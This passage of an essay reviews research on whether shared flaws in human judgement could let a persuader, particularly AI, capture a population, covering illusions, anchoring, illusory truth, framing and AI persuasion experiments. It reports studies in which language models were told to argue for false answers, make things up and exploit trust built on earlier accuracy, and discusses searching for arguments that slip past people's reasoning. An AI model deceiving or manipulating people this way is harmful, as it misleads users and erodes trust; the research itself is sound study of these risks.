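If Amir and Firestone are right, the Müller-Lyer figure is a shared exploit, though a modest one. A single drawing would mislead nearly everyone, wherever they grew up and however much psychology they had read. This fits the evolutionary argument for a shared mental design, since a by-product of that design should be shared too. No large group of people could be relied on to see the lines correctly, and a machine might also fail, since a computer model of the brain's visual pathway reproduces the illusion. But measuring the lines with a ruler takes seconds, and people everywhere accept the result. The illusion is dangerous mainly when people have no time to measure, as when a driver judges a gap in traffic, or no reason to suspect that they should.

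McCauley and Henrich's view would leave more natural protection, because people from different surroundings could say that the lines look equal to them. There would be fewer such people as more children grew up in cities. Lectures and warning labels could not restore the protection, because on this view people acquire the illusion slowly, from what they see as they grow up. To get rid of it, a society would have to change what its children see and wait about twenty years.

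People's surroundings might instead change only the strength of an illusion. A persuader could then expect the same picture to push people everywhere in the same direction, but by different amounts. If a typical viewer sees one line as 28 per cent longer, someone a quarter as susceptible would still see it as 7 per cent longer, which could decide a close comparison.

The Namibian results count most against the idea that one picture could fool everyone. If villagers and Londoners see different things in the same figure, a persuader would have to find out what each group sees and make a picture for each, which is tailored persuasion. The groups could also correct each other. Michael Muthukrishna, one of the researchers, told the journal *Science* that people who see only rectangles need colleagues who see the circles, blue News reports. This works well for the Coffer figure because anyone who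 sees the circles can trace them for the others.

Individuals, like groups, differ in how strongly they see illusions. *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?* measured people's susceptibility to 13 illusions and found little or no correlation between one illusion and another. Someone who resists one illusion is therefore about as likely as anybody else to see the next, so a persuader could reach more people by using several, just as a campaign can with independent arguments. But the illusions would all have to support the same falsehood, and it is hard to think of one that could be supported equally well by making a line look longer, a circle look smaller or a wall look crooked.

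## When a persistent bias becomes a false belief

Someone who has measured the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure still sees them as unequal but no longer believes they are. The illusion therefore lacks the most important feature of capture, a lasting effect on what people believe. If every shared flaw in human minds worked this way, people could live with all of them.

Errors of judgement are harder to separate from belief. Someone who guesses how many doctors work in a town has no separate impression to check the guess against. If seeing an unrelated number raised the guess, that person believes the inflated figure, and it doesn't feel inflated. Whether the error lasts depends on what is available to correct it.

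### What a ruler does

A ruler gives people an outside check on the lines' lengths, even if they have never heard of the illusion. Correcting a judgement without an outside check is much harder. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) lists the conditions: people must know that a bias has affected them, want to correct it, know which way and how far it pushed their answer, and have enough control over that answer to undo the push. With a ruler, they can skip most of this, including working out how far their eyes misled them, but they still have to use the ruler and trust it more than their eyes.

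### Warnings about a stray number

Wilson and colleagues studied anchoring, in which a number that people have just considered pulls their next estimate towards it. In the last of their five studies, 408 psychology students guessed how many doctors the local phone book listed. Students who simply guessed averaged 219. The rest first copied down an ID number of about 1,930 and said whether it was higher or lower than the number of doctors. One of these groups averaged 745.

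Seven of the eight groups with an ID number also read a warning that a number in their heads could affect their answers, and were asked not to let it. The wording and timing varied, but every group guessed significantly higher than the students without an ID number. Three groups learned in advance that a large number would push their guesses up, and their averages were between 487 and 539, more than twice the average for students who had seen no number.

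The warnings may have helped a little. Students who read, wrongly, that large numbers push guesses down averaged 641, so people seem to have adjusted in the direction their warning suggested. The group that first averaged 745 read its warning after guessing and then lowered its average, but not by enough. Wilson and colleagues think the students couldn't tell how much the ID number had affected their guesses, so they didn't know how much to subtract.

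Most students also thought the number had hardly affected them. Those who reported no effect at all guessed 365 on average. The warnings changed how much students thought the number influenced other people, but not how much they thought it influenced them. If a government publicised a shared exploit, its citizens might likewise conclude that it worked on everyone else. In a smaller study, offering a restaurant dinner for the most accurate guess didn't weaken the effect either.

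Knowing about the subject helped people more than knowing about the bias. In another study, 116 students played a supposed quiz game, and some of them drew the number 1,930 from a bag before guessing how many countries belonged to the United Nations. Drawing the number raised the guesses of students who said they knew little about the question, but not of those who said they knew more. A rough memory of the right answer, then 159, is a modest outside check because it didn't come from the number drawn. Wilson and colleagues left the more knowledgeable students out of their test of warnings, so their finding that warnings failed applies to people who had little else to go on.

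Experts can still be vulnerable. Wilson and colleagues mention an experiment in which estate agents valued a house more highly when their information pack gave a higher asking price. Their response is less clearly a mistake, because an asking price is some evidence of what a house is worth.

Warnings may work better when people supply the starting number themselves. Someone estimating the freezing point of vodka, for example, might start from the freezing point of water and adjust downwards. Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, found that a warning made people adjust further from their own starting numbers, but not from numbers the experimenter gave them. The experiment on warnings had only 48 participants. If the result is right, warnings are least useful when somebody else has chosen the number, as a persuader would.

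Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported trials in 2015 in which training reduced bias. Training could succeed where the warnings failed because practice can show people the size of their errors as well as the direction. Someone who has overestimated by 300 doctors several times has a much better idea of how much to subtract.

Any of the Virginia students could also have corrected the error by opening the phone book and counting. Anchoring does more lasting harm where nobody can look up the answer, such as when a jury sets damages for a ruined reputation.

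### Statements that people have read before

People are more likely to judge a statement true if they have read it before, probably because familiar sentences are easier to take in. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. In a typical experiment, participants read some statements and rate how interesting they are. They then judge whether each statement in a longer list is true, and the list includes the ones they have already read. Most psychologists assumed that knowledge would prevent the effect, so people who knew that the Pacific is the largest ocean on Earth would not come to believe it was the Atlantic by reading so twice. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio et al., 2015) tested this assumption and found that repetition made statements seem truer even when participants had the relevant knowledge.

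Fazio and colleagues compared two accounts of how people make these judgements. In one, people search their memory first, and rely on how easy the sentence feels only if they find nothing. In the other, people accept a sentence if it feels easy, and search their memory only if it doesn't.

The accounts make very different predictions about falsehoods. Suppose repetition makes people ten percentage points more likely to rely on the feeling of ease, and they can remember the right answer nine times in ten. If people consult their knowledge first, repetition can raise their acceptance of falsehoods by one point at most, because it matters only when they can't remember the answer. If they rely on ease first, repetition raises acceptance by nearly ten points. Fazio and colleagues found that the second account fitted their results better.

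*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that conclusion. In the original version of the knowledge-first account, different parameter values gave identical predictions, so nobody could tell from the data which values were right. The paper fixes this problem and also allows for people finding it harder to reject a false statement than to confirm a true one. After these changes, the two accounts did about equally well on seven earlier datasets.

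The paper then reports two new experiments. In one, 198 people judged statements that were true, plausible but false, or plainly absurd. The effect of repetition was 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for absurd ones. The knowledge-first account fitted these results well and its rival fitted them badly.

In the other experiment, 126 students saw either a helpful fact or an irrelevant one before each statement. For example, they might read that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't, and then judge the claim that a helicopter is an aeroplane without an engine. The helpful facts made students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not measurably reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first account again fit better than its rival, though this time neither fit well.

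So repetition probably still works on people who know better, but less strongly when a claim is absurd. In both experiments, it also had a weak effect compared with whether the statement was true. Ticking "true" is also not the same as holding a settled belief. Someone who hurries through a list of 120 statements and marks the one about the Atlantic as true might still answer correctly if asked which ocean is largest, and a map would settle the question for anyone unsure.

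### Philosophers and the order of questions

People can't look up the answers to moral questions in maps or phone books, but they might hope that training in careful thought would help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested professional philosophers on two well-known problems.

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, someone can save them by switching it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path. People's answer about one case can depend on whether they have just judged the other. The second problem concerns a disease that will kill 600 people unless the government acts. In the usual version, one programme saves 200 people for certain, while the other has a one-third chance of saving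 everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another version describes the first programme as one in which 400 people die. The outcomes are the same, but people tend to prefer the certain option when the wording is about lives saved and the gamble when it is about deaths.

The order of the cases and the wording of the options both substantially affected the philosophers, who were no less susceptible than academics in other fields. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario or other ways of describing it, but this did not reduce either effect. An earlier draft, *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, reports that even high levels of academic expertise did not appear to help.

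This is evidence against the idea that a population of philosophers would be immune to such influences. But a pause during a questionnaire is a very weak substitute for years of argument. In a seminar, somebody would probably point out that saving 200 of 600 people means letting 400 die. Everyone could confirm this by subtraction, and those whose answer had depended on the wording would see that they needed to reconsider it.

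Subtraction wouldn't tell them which programme to choose, though. A philosopher who prefers the certain option in one wording and the gamble in the other has made a mistake somewhere, but could remove the inconsistency by changing either answer. The arithmetic shows that the wording influenced the philosopher, but not what the philosopher would have thought without that influence.

### Learning whether to trust an adviser

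People who can't check a claim themselves often ask someone else, and then they have to judge whether that adviser is any good. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how well people judge this when the adviser is an AI system.

Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. Participants rated their confidence, discussed five questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and then answered those five again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. The researchers told it to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer and allowed it to make things up. Participants knew only that their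 adviser might not always be correct.

The adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

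| Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser had been right four times | Right twice | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one they were least sure of (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| The one they were least sure of (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Their most confident correct answer (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Their most confident correct answer (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

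In Experiment 3, the adviser was always wrong in the fifth conversation. The 67 per cent who followed the previously accurate adviser therefore gave up a correct answer for a false one, although they had started about 95 per cent confident on average.

Their decision was more reasonable than it sounds. By Laplace's rule of succession, an adviser who has been right four times out of four has a 5/6 chance of being right again. Across the study, when participants were at least 90 per cent confident in an answer, they were right only 55 per cent of the time. If those two figures are right and the errors are independent, someone who disagrees with the adviser has only about a 20 per cent chance of being right. Feedback had given these participants good reason to trust the adviser, and the researchers then used that trust to mislead them.

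Feedback on earlier questions gives people an outside check on an adviser's past answers, but not on its next claim. A dishonest adviser could exploit this by telling the truth when people could verify its claims and lying when they couldn't. People who checked its record carefully might then trust it more than people who never checked.

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be due to chance, but the 48 per cent is still worrying. Those participants had heard four false arguments in a row, and nearly half then let the same adviser talk them out of a correct answer, when only about 3 per cent would have been expected to switch by chance.

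In the early conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with participants who got no feedback, it persuaded them 81 per cent of the time if it was right and 48 per cent if it was wrong. Participants could resist some of the false arguments, but doing so didn't make them warier of the adviser later. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

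Even feedback did not always make people cautious enough. In Experiment 1, participants whose adviser had been wrong four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 per cent adopted its answer in the fifth conversation. That conversation covered the question they knew least about, and about 40 per cent might have switched by chance. They also thought the adviser was about equally likely to be making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

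A claim's truth gave it an advantage only under some conditions. When Jones and colleagues combined the four experiments, participants who were 50 per cent confident were about as easy to persuade of a false answer as of a true one. At 90 per cent confidence, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. The advantage also seems to have depended on conversation, because it disappeared when the adviser stated an answer without arguing for it. The fourth experiment used GPT-5 and also let some participants play the adviser. Human advisers succeeded 65 per cent of the time when arguing for the truth and 33 per cent when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78 and 63 per cent for the AI. Arguing for a falsehood seems to have reduced the AI's success less than the humans', though the difference between the two gaps was not statistically reliable.

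Participants who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers at the start, but were not clearly harder to persuade. This is a weak test of expertise, because students rated their own knowledge and only 3 per cent of the ratings were "advanced". The adviser's success rate fell by about four percentage points for each standard deviation increase in how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking, so even those far above average would have been only modestly harder to persuade.

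The first three experiments used undergraduates at one American university, and the fourth used American adults recruited online. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, all five conversations took place in one sitting, and the researchers didn't check whether people still believed the false answers a week later. Few people care how smooth the Earth is, so participants may have given up their answers more easily than they would give up a political or moral conviction. Jones and colleagues don't claim that their results extend to politics or ethics. Feedback in real life is also rarely as quick or clear as it was in the experiments. Someone who follows bad career advice may not find out for years, and may then blame the economy instead of the advice.

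### Whether careful thought can catch a bad argument

AI safety researchers have disagreed about how far people can protect themselves by thinking carefully. The dispute began with a comparison between people and machine-learning systems. Engineers can make changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice but cause an image classifier to mistake a bus for an ostrich. Such inputs are called *adversarial examples*. One researcher argued that human values probably have similar weaknesses, because human minds were shaped by evolution, which has little foresight. On this view, people may judge sensibly in a small range of situations and badly in almost all others.

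A sceptic replied that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly and notice the limits of their own knowledge, which should help them detect misleading inputs. The sceptic expected quick intuitions about value to go badly wrong in unfamiliar circumstances, but didn't think this was obviously true of explicit reasoning.

The researcher who made the comparison agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two conflict. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone wants to believe something and finds clever reasons for it. A person can also be so confident in one that they ignore the other. This check might stop most human manipulators but still fail against a much more powerful search for arguments that get past it. The researcher suggested cults and conspiracy theories as cases where even human manipulators had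 succeeded.

The sceptic mostly accepted this, but pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in conditions very unlike those in which humans evolved. People have used it to land on the Moon, for example. Image classifiers, by contrast, can fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they were trained on.

The point about search is the strongest part of the worried researcher's case. Suppose careful thought catches 999 of every 1,000 bad arguments. That would protect people very well against bad arguments they met at random. But a persuader who could test 5,000 bad arguments on an accurate model of the audience would find about five that got through, and could use only those. The audience would then catch none of the bad arguments it heard, even though it could reason as well as before. How realistic this is depends on how accurate the model is and whether the same few arguments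 get past nearly everyone.

The experiments partly support both sides. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues resisted false claims better than true ones when they were confident and could discuss them, as the sceptic would expect. But a language model still changed many of their minds, even though it only argued its assigned side and did not search for the most effective falsehood. Encouraging philosophers to reflect didn't remove the influence of wording either. Explicit reasoning seems most reliable when it ends in something people can verify, such as a sum or a rocket that reaches orbit.

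### Questions of value

For questions of value, there may be nothing comparable for people to verify. Another participant in the discussion asked how human values could be vulnerable to adversarial examples. An image classifier that calls a bus an ostrich is wrong because the picture shows a bus. If a person's values are themselves the standard, it is unclear what they could get wrong. The worried researcher answered that values may make sense only in familiar situations and produce more or less random responses elsewhere. Nobody should treat a random response as what the person really values. That seems right, but it leaves open how to tell a random response from a genuine discovery, since many people must have found the case against slavery strange when they first heard it.

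Some partial checks remain. Moral arguments often rely on factual claims that people can test, such as whether a punishment deters crime. People can also keep the facts the same and change the presentation. If researchers show the trolley cases to one group in one order and to another group in the reverse order, any consistent difference between the groups' answers shows that order had an effect, even if the researchers don't know the right answer to the trolley problem. A society deliberating about its values could routinely vary the order, wording and speaker before it accepted an important argument.

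Asking a question in different orders and wordings would expose exploits that depend on a particular presentation, but it would miss a flaw that every presentation triggered. For example, if people accepted a moral view because it flattered them, they would probably accept it in every version of the question, and their consistent answers would look like evidence that the view was sound.

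## How many people today's best persuaders move

Stray numbers, repetition and wording can shift people's answers, but the researchers who studied these effects were not trying to persuade as many people as possible. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI systems with some of the most persuasive humans they could find. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, and registered their plans before collecting data.

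In the first three experiments, participants rated how much they agreed with one of ten UK policy proposals, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a partner, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The partner was either a person or an AI system, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

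To find strong human persuaders, the researchers held a four-round tournament for 1,154 online workers and invited the best to take part. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. Before the second experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. For the third experiment, the researchers hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best performers in each group could win £1,000.

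| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused (points) | How much more the AI systems caused (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

These shifts are measured against the control group. Adding the two figures in each row gives the average shift the AI systems caused, 13 or 14 points depending on which experiments the estimate covers. No individual matched that, and the most persuasive of the 275 people in the first two experiments, a coached debater, caused an estimated shift of 9.9 points.

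The AI systems were also reliably more persuasive than the humans in 45 of 49 overlapping groups of participants. The researchers formed these groups by dividing participants in 14 ways, using characteristics such as demographics, politics and psychology. The AI systems' lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue and among people who already agreed with the proposal, perhaps because their views had less room to shift towards it. But all the participants were English-speaking adults who had signed up for online studies, so the results may not apply to people who would refuse such a conversation.

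Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked with humans. A conversion can be small, because someone who starts at 45 on the scale needs to move only a few points to become a supporter. Some people would also have crossed the midpoint just by answering a little differently the second time. Even at 48 per cent, the most persuasive systems in the study were far from moving nearly everyone in one conversation.

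The AI systems' lead seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In the second experiment, the researchers also tested AI systems limited to human length and speed. These made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

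In the fourth experiment, participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking with a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. AI can therefore change what people do as well as what they say in surveys, at least when little is at stake.

Capture has to last, but most of these effects faded without anyone arguing against them. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their proposals five to ten months after the conversation. In this group, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations either.

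### What an average hides

Nobody can tell from an average shift of 14 points how many people moved. Everyone might have moved 14 points, or 28 per cent might have moved 50 points while the rest didn't move. Or 60 per cent might have moved 30 points towards the proposal while the other 40 per cent moved 10 points away.

These possibilities have very different implications for shared exploits. If everyone moves 14 points, the message works on the whole population and a stronger version might work better, whereas if 72 per cent don't move, most people are immune to it. Comparing groups doesn't show which is true, because if 28 per cent of the young and 28 per cent of the old each move 50 points and nobody else moves, both groups still average 14. The 48 per cent of opponents who changed sides don't show it either, because they could have moved a little or a lot.

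This limits what we can conclude from the best-known evidence that people respond to persuasion alike. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that people on both sides of politics change their minds roughly in parallel in response to information. The book draws on 23 randomised experiments, according to the research network EGAP. Coppock gave Yale Alumni Magazine the example of evidence that free school lunches reduce the dropout rate. It can make both supporters and opponents like the policy more, though they will still disagree.

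Coppock's 2019 draft of the opening chapter of *Persuasion in Parallel* describes an experiment with a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul, who wanted everyone to pay the same rate of income tax. The researchers ran it once with about 1,000 online workers and once with journalists, lawyers and other people connected to policymaking. Democrats and Republicans started far apart, but reading the article moved both by half a point to one point on a seven-point scale.

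The strong version of Coppock's thesis, which he says is easy to refute, is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone. The weak version is that information doesn't move some people towards a view and others away from it. None of the experiments in his book found such a backlash, though other researchers have reported some. Typical effects are about five percentage points, and a third to a half of that remains after ten days.

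This is good evidence that a persuader who wins over some Democrats with facts won't usually drive Republicans away. It is much weaker evidence about individuals. Each person either reads the article or doesn't, so no experimenter can see how the same person would have answered that day otherwise. A group's average could rise even if many of its members ignored the article and a few moved against its position.

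Researchers can learn more from the spread of the changes. If everyone moved 14 points, the changes would be no more spread out than in the control group. If 28 per cent moved 50 points and the rest didn't move, the effect would have a standard deviation of about 22 points across people, which should be easy to see in a large experiment.

Researchers can also count the people whose scores change by more than measurement error would explain. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) used this method on people who had talked with an AI designed to make them more intellectually humble. By this standard, 14.5 per cent improved, compared with 4.5 per cent of a control group. The conversation therefore seems to have measurably changed about one person in ten. Others may have changed by less than the test could detect.

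Software can also search for groups that respond differently. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tried this in experiments on whether personalised AI-written scenarios make distant policy risks feel closer. In the second experiment, the only difference that survived a correction for testing many traits was that the scenarios had less effect on people who reported more familiarity. But such a search finds only differences linked to something the researchers measured, so it can miss people who resist for other reasons.

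The most informative design tests the same people many times. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), which is not about persuasion, used many rounds of betting to estimate each participant's chance of betting correctly. The estimates ranged from below 25 per cent to above 95 per cent, a spread that the group average did not show.

To do the same for persuasion, an experimenter could give each person twenty conversations on different issues, half with a persuasive AI and half with one that talked about something else. If ratings varied randomly by 20 points from one conversation to the next, the estimated effect on any one person would typically be off by about 9 points, too much to identify who was immune. But the experiment would show whether people who moved a lot on some issues also moved a lot on others. That matters because a campaign with many arguments can move almost everyone unless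 the same people resist them all.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) came closer to this design in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. The researchers paid participants for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two choices per question. Most participants chatted with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer, and they paid the human persuaders for success.

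People chose Claude's answer 67.5 per cent of the time and the human persuader's answer 59.9 per cent of the time. Someone who ignored the persuader would still have chosen the same answer about half the time. With Claude, individual rates ranged from 10 to 100 per cent, partly because of luck. If everyone had the same 67.5 per cent chance on every question, rates over ten questions would have a standard deviation of about 15 points. The actual standard deviation was 20 points, which implies that people's underlying rates varied with a standard deviation of about 14 points. Some people seemed much easier to lead than others, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people who scored higher on a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion tended to give way more often.

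### Whether a flood of facts is an exploit

An AI that persuades people by telling them facts may simply be giving them good reasons. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues, in which the researchers instructed the models to use one of eight strategies. Offering facts and evidence worked best, with an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as they could. Two well-known techniques did worse than this plain instruction: reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which usually involves asking people about their own experiences and listening without judgement.

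The 2026 experiments also suggest that people were responding to content. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by only about 7.

In the 2025 study, a model with web search rated 81 per cent of the claims accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

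Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. Conversations using this combination contained about 22 factual claims each, and 29.7 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0 per cent in the average conversation.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to keep producing relevant claims runs short of true ones. The result is somewhat reassuring because lying more doesn't make a persuader more effective, although one who doesn't care about the truth still has no reason to avoid lying.

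Persuasion is an exploit when it doesn't respond to the merits of the conclusion, and the 2026 results look bad by that standard. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about equally strongly. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in the groups' persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75 per cent. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up.

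Still, it is sometimes reasonable to believe a stranger's plausible claim. People who can't check what they hear, but know that most such claims are true, should change their minds a little. But they would probably change their minds just as much if more of the claims were false. Accurate claims can also mislead. Thirty-seven true facts in favour of a policy are weak evidence for it if the persuader has left out thirty-seven equally good ones against it.

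The data also don't show why a larger number of claims is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim might add a little weight to the case, as evidence should. A longer list might instead be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. Or people might judge a case by the number of arguments without weighing them, which would be a flaw in their reasoning, and possibly a widely shared one.

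A confident style may also help. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than the human persuaders did, and that this seemed to account for part of its lead. But the AI systems in the 2026 experiments used fewer such words than their human rivals and still persuaded more people, so the style isn't essential.

The 2025 study is also a small test of the worry that a persuader could search for arguments that get past people's defences. The researchers trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, another model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the average shift for two open-source models, but only about 0.6 points for leading commercial ones. Giving models information about the listener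 added about 0.4 points.

These gains are modest, which counts against the idea that current systems have found a way to persuade each person. But the method only chose among a dozen replies that followed the same strategy, a much narrower search than one through every argument that anyone could make. The method also made a small open-source model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so a persuader might not need a large budget.

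### Learning to resist

People in the quiz experiment were harder to persuade of wrong answers than of right ones. Those who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent of the answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4 per cent when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. The fall was larger than the rise because people had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Claude's arguments for right answers corrected about 41 per cent of the answers that would have been wrong, while its arguments for wrong answers spoiled about 22 per cent of those that would have been right.

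Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on. On the first question, people chose its answer about 13 percentage points more often than they chose a human persuader's. That lead shrank by about one point per question, so by the tenth question it would have been about four points. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. DeepSeek v3, a model tested in a second experiment, showed a similar pattern. The human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the beginning.

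Liu and colleagues think that people learned to distrust the models after catching them arguing for wrong answers. People who remained at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer despite Claude's argument for the wrong one later chose Claude's answers 60.5 per cent of the time instead of 72.6 per cent. A similar experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. The models also repeated rhetorical patterns more than humans did, which may have made their tactics easier to spot.

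This is more encouraging than the finding by Jones and colleagues that an adviser's record made no detectable difference to people who got no feedback. But people could catch Claude giving a wrong answer only when they already knew the right one. Policy debates have no set of correct answers to check against, and participants who discussed policy in the 2026 experiments showed little sign of noticing false claims.

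Many believers in conspiracy theories have already heard the case against them, which might make them harder to persuade. Liu and colleagues cite research in which a conversation with GPT-4 still durably reduced people's belief in a wide range of these theories, including claims that the moon landings were fake. As with an average shift towards a policy, an average reduction in belief can include people whose belief didn't change at all. Language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so truth alone can't explain their success in talking people out of them.

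### The case that people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in his book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are much less gullible than many intellectuals have thought. UNE's summary of his talk, also titled *Not Born Yesterday*, mentions the failures of mass persuasion, from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns.

In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Mercier argued from evolution that communication can last only if both sides usually benefit. If listening did people more harm than good, they would have evolved to stop. He says chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to show them where something is, because they have little reason to trust one another. Humans could become more open because they also became better at checking what others told them, a combination Mercier calls "open vigilance". If he is right, any trick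 that let speakers regularly fool their listeners should have died out long ago, because listeners would have learned to spot it or stopped paying attention.

Mercier accepts that human minds evolved in a very different environment, but thinks the usual result today is stubbornness. People who hold false beliefs about vaccines or elections have mostly heard the truth somewhere and rejected it. He also doubts that AI can persuade many people, because people already have far more to read than they have time for, and another thousand articles would go unread. He grants that conversation is more powerful, and says the philosopher Peter Singer would probably persuade many more of his readers if Singer could talk to each of them. But Mercier found it hard to see how anyone could do this on a large scale.

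The economist Bryan Caplan was blunter in a 2023 interview, also with 80,000 Hours. He was confident that the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself, saying that "words don't work that way."

Caplan is very probably right about the ten words. The AI systems in the 2026 experiments wrote nearly 2,000 words in a typical conversation and moved opinions about public policy by about 14 points out of 100. If they persuade people mainly by making many claims, they could do very little with ten words.

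But capture requires far less than his example, in which a tiny message must make someone act at once against their strongest interest. A population could be captured over many years by a view that requires almost no sacrifice from each person who holds it, and the persuader would not need to control anything else they did. Caplan accepts that slow influence works. Earlier in the same interview, discussing the news, he said it was very hard for a psychologically normal person to listen to a very biased source for a long time without starting to absorb its views.

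Mercier's argument has a different weakness, which one of his own examples helps to explain. Some gazelles jump up and down when they see a pack of wild dogs. The dogs can rely on this as a sign of fitness because a sick or injured gazelle can't do it. Similarly, listeners had reason to be impressed by a speaker who could answer every objection with a dozen relevant facts, because such a speaker used to be someone who had studied the subject. An AI can now produce a dozen relevant claims in a second, true or false, for any side. If people still treat a long list of facts as a sign of knowledge, a habit that protected them well against human persuaders now leaves them vulnerable to AI.

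No experiment has confirmed this explanation, but it fits the finding that the AI systems lost their lead when they had to write like humans. Mercier could reply that people will learn to discount long lists of facts, as the quiz takers learned to discount Claude. They may, but they would then discount good arguments too, as people do when they distrust any clever argument.

His doubt about scale has also weakened since 2024. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Attention is still scarce. Participants in the experiments were paid to talk about policy for 14 minutes, and most people would rather do something else. But people who already ask a chatbot for recipes and medical advice need less incentive to hear its opinion of a new law.

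So far, the evidence on single conversations supports the sceptics. About half of the people who opposed a proposal still didn't support it after talking with an AI that outperformed world champion debaters, and most of the average shift was gone within a year. There is much less evidence for the sceptics' idea that people reliably notice when someone is misleading them.

The effect of many conversations is an open question. If each one left a lasting shift of 1.9 points and the shifts added up, moving someone 50 points would take about 26 conversations. But the shifts might not add up, since later conversations could repeat what the person had already heard. People might also grow warier with each conversation, or come to trust the AI more. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a subject for future research.

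## How a whole population could be captured

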